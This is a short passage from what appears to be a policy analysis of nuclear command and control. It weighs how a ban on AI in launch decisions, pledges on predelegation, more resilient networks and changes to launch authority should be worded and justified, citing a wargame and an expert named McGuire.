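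Even cheap measures can do some harm. A badly worded ban might keep AI out of early warning, where McGuire expects it to help, and a vague pledge might reassure people without restricting predelegation. Better wording can fix both problems. More resilient networks cost far more, but they can be justified separately because they help the president's order get through. The argument for changing who can launch depends much more on how leaders behave under cyber attack, so it would make sense to count the automation and predelegation orders in the existing response plans before citing the game to support that change.
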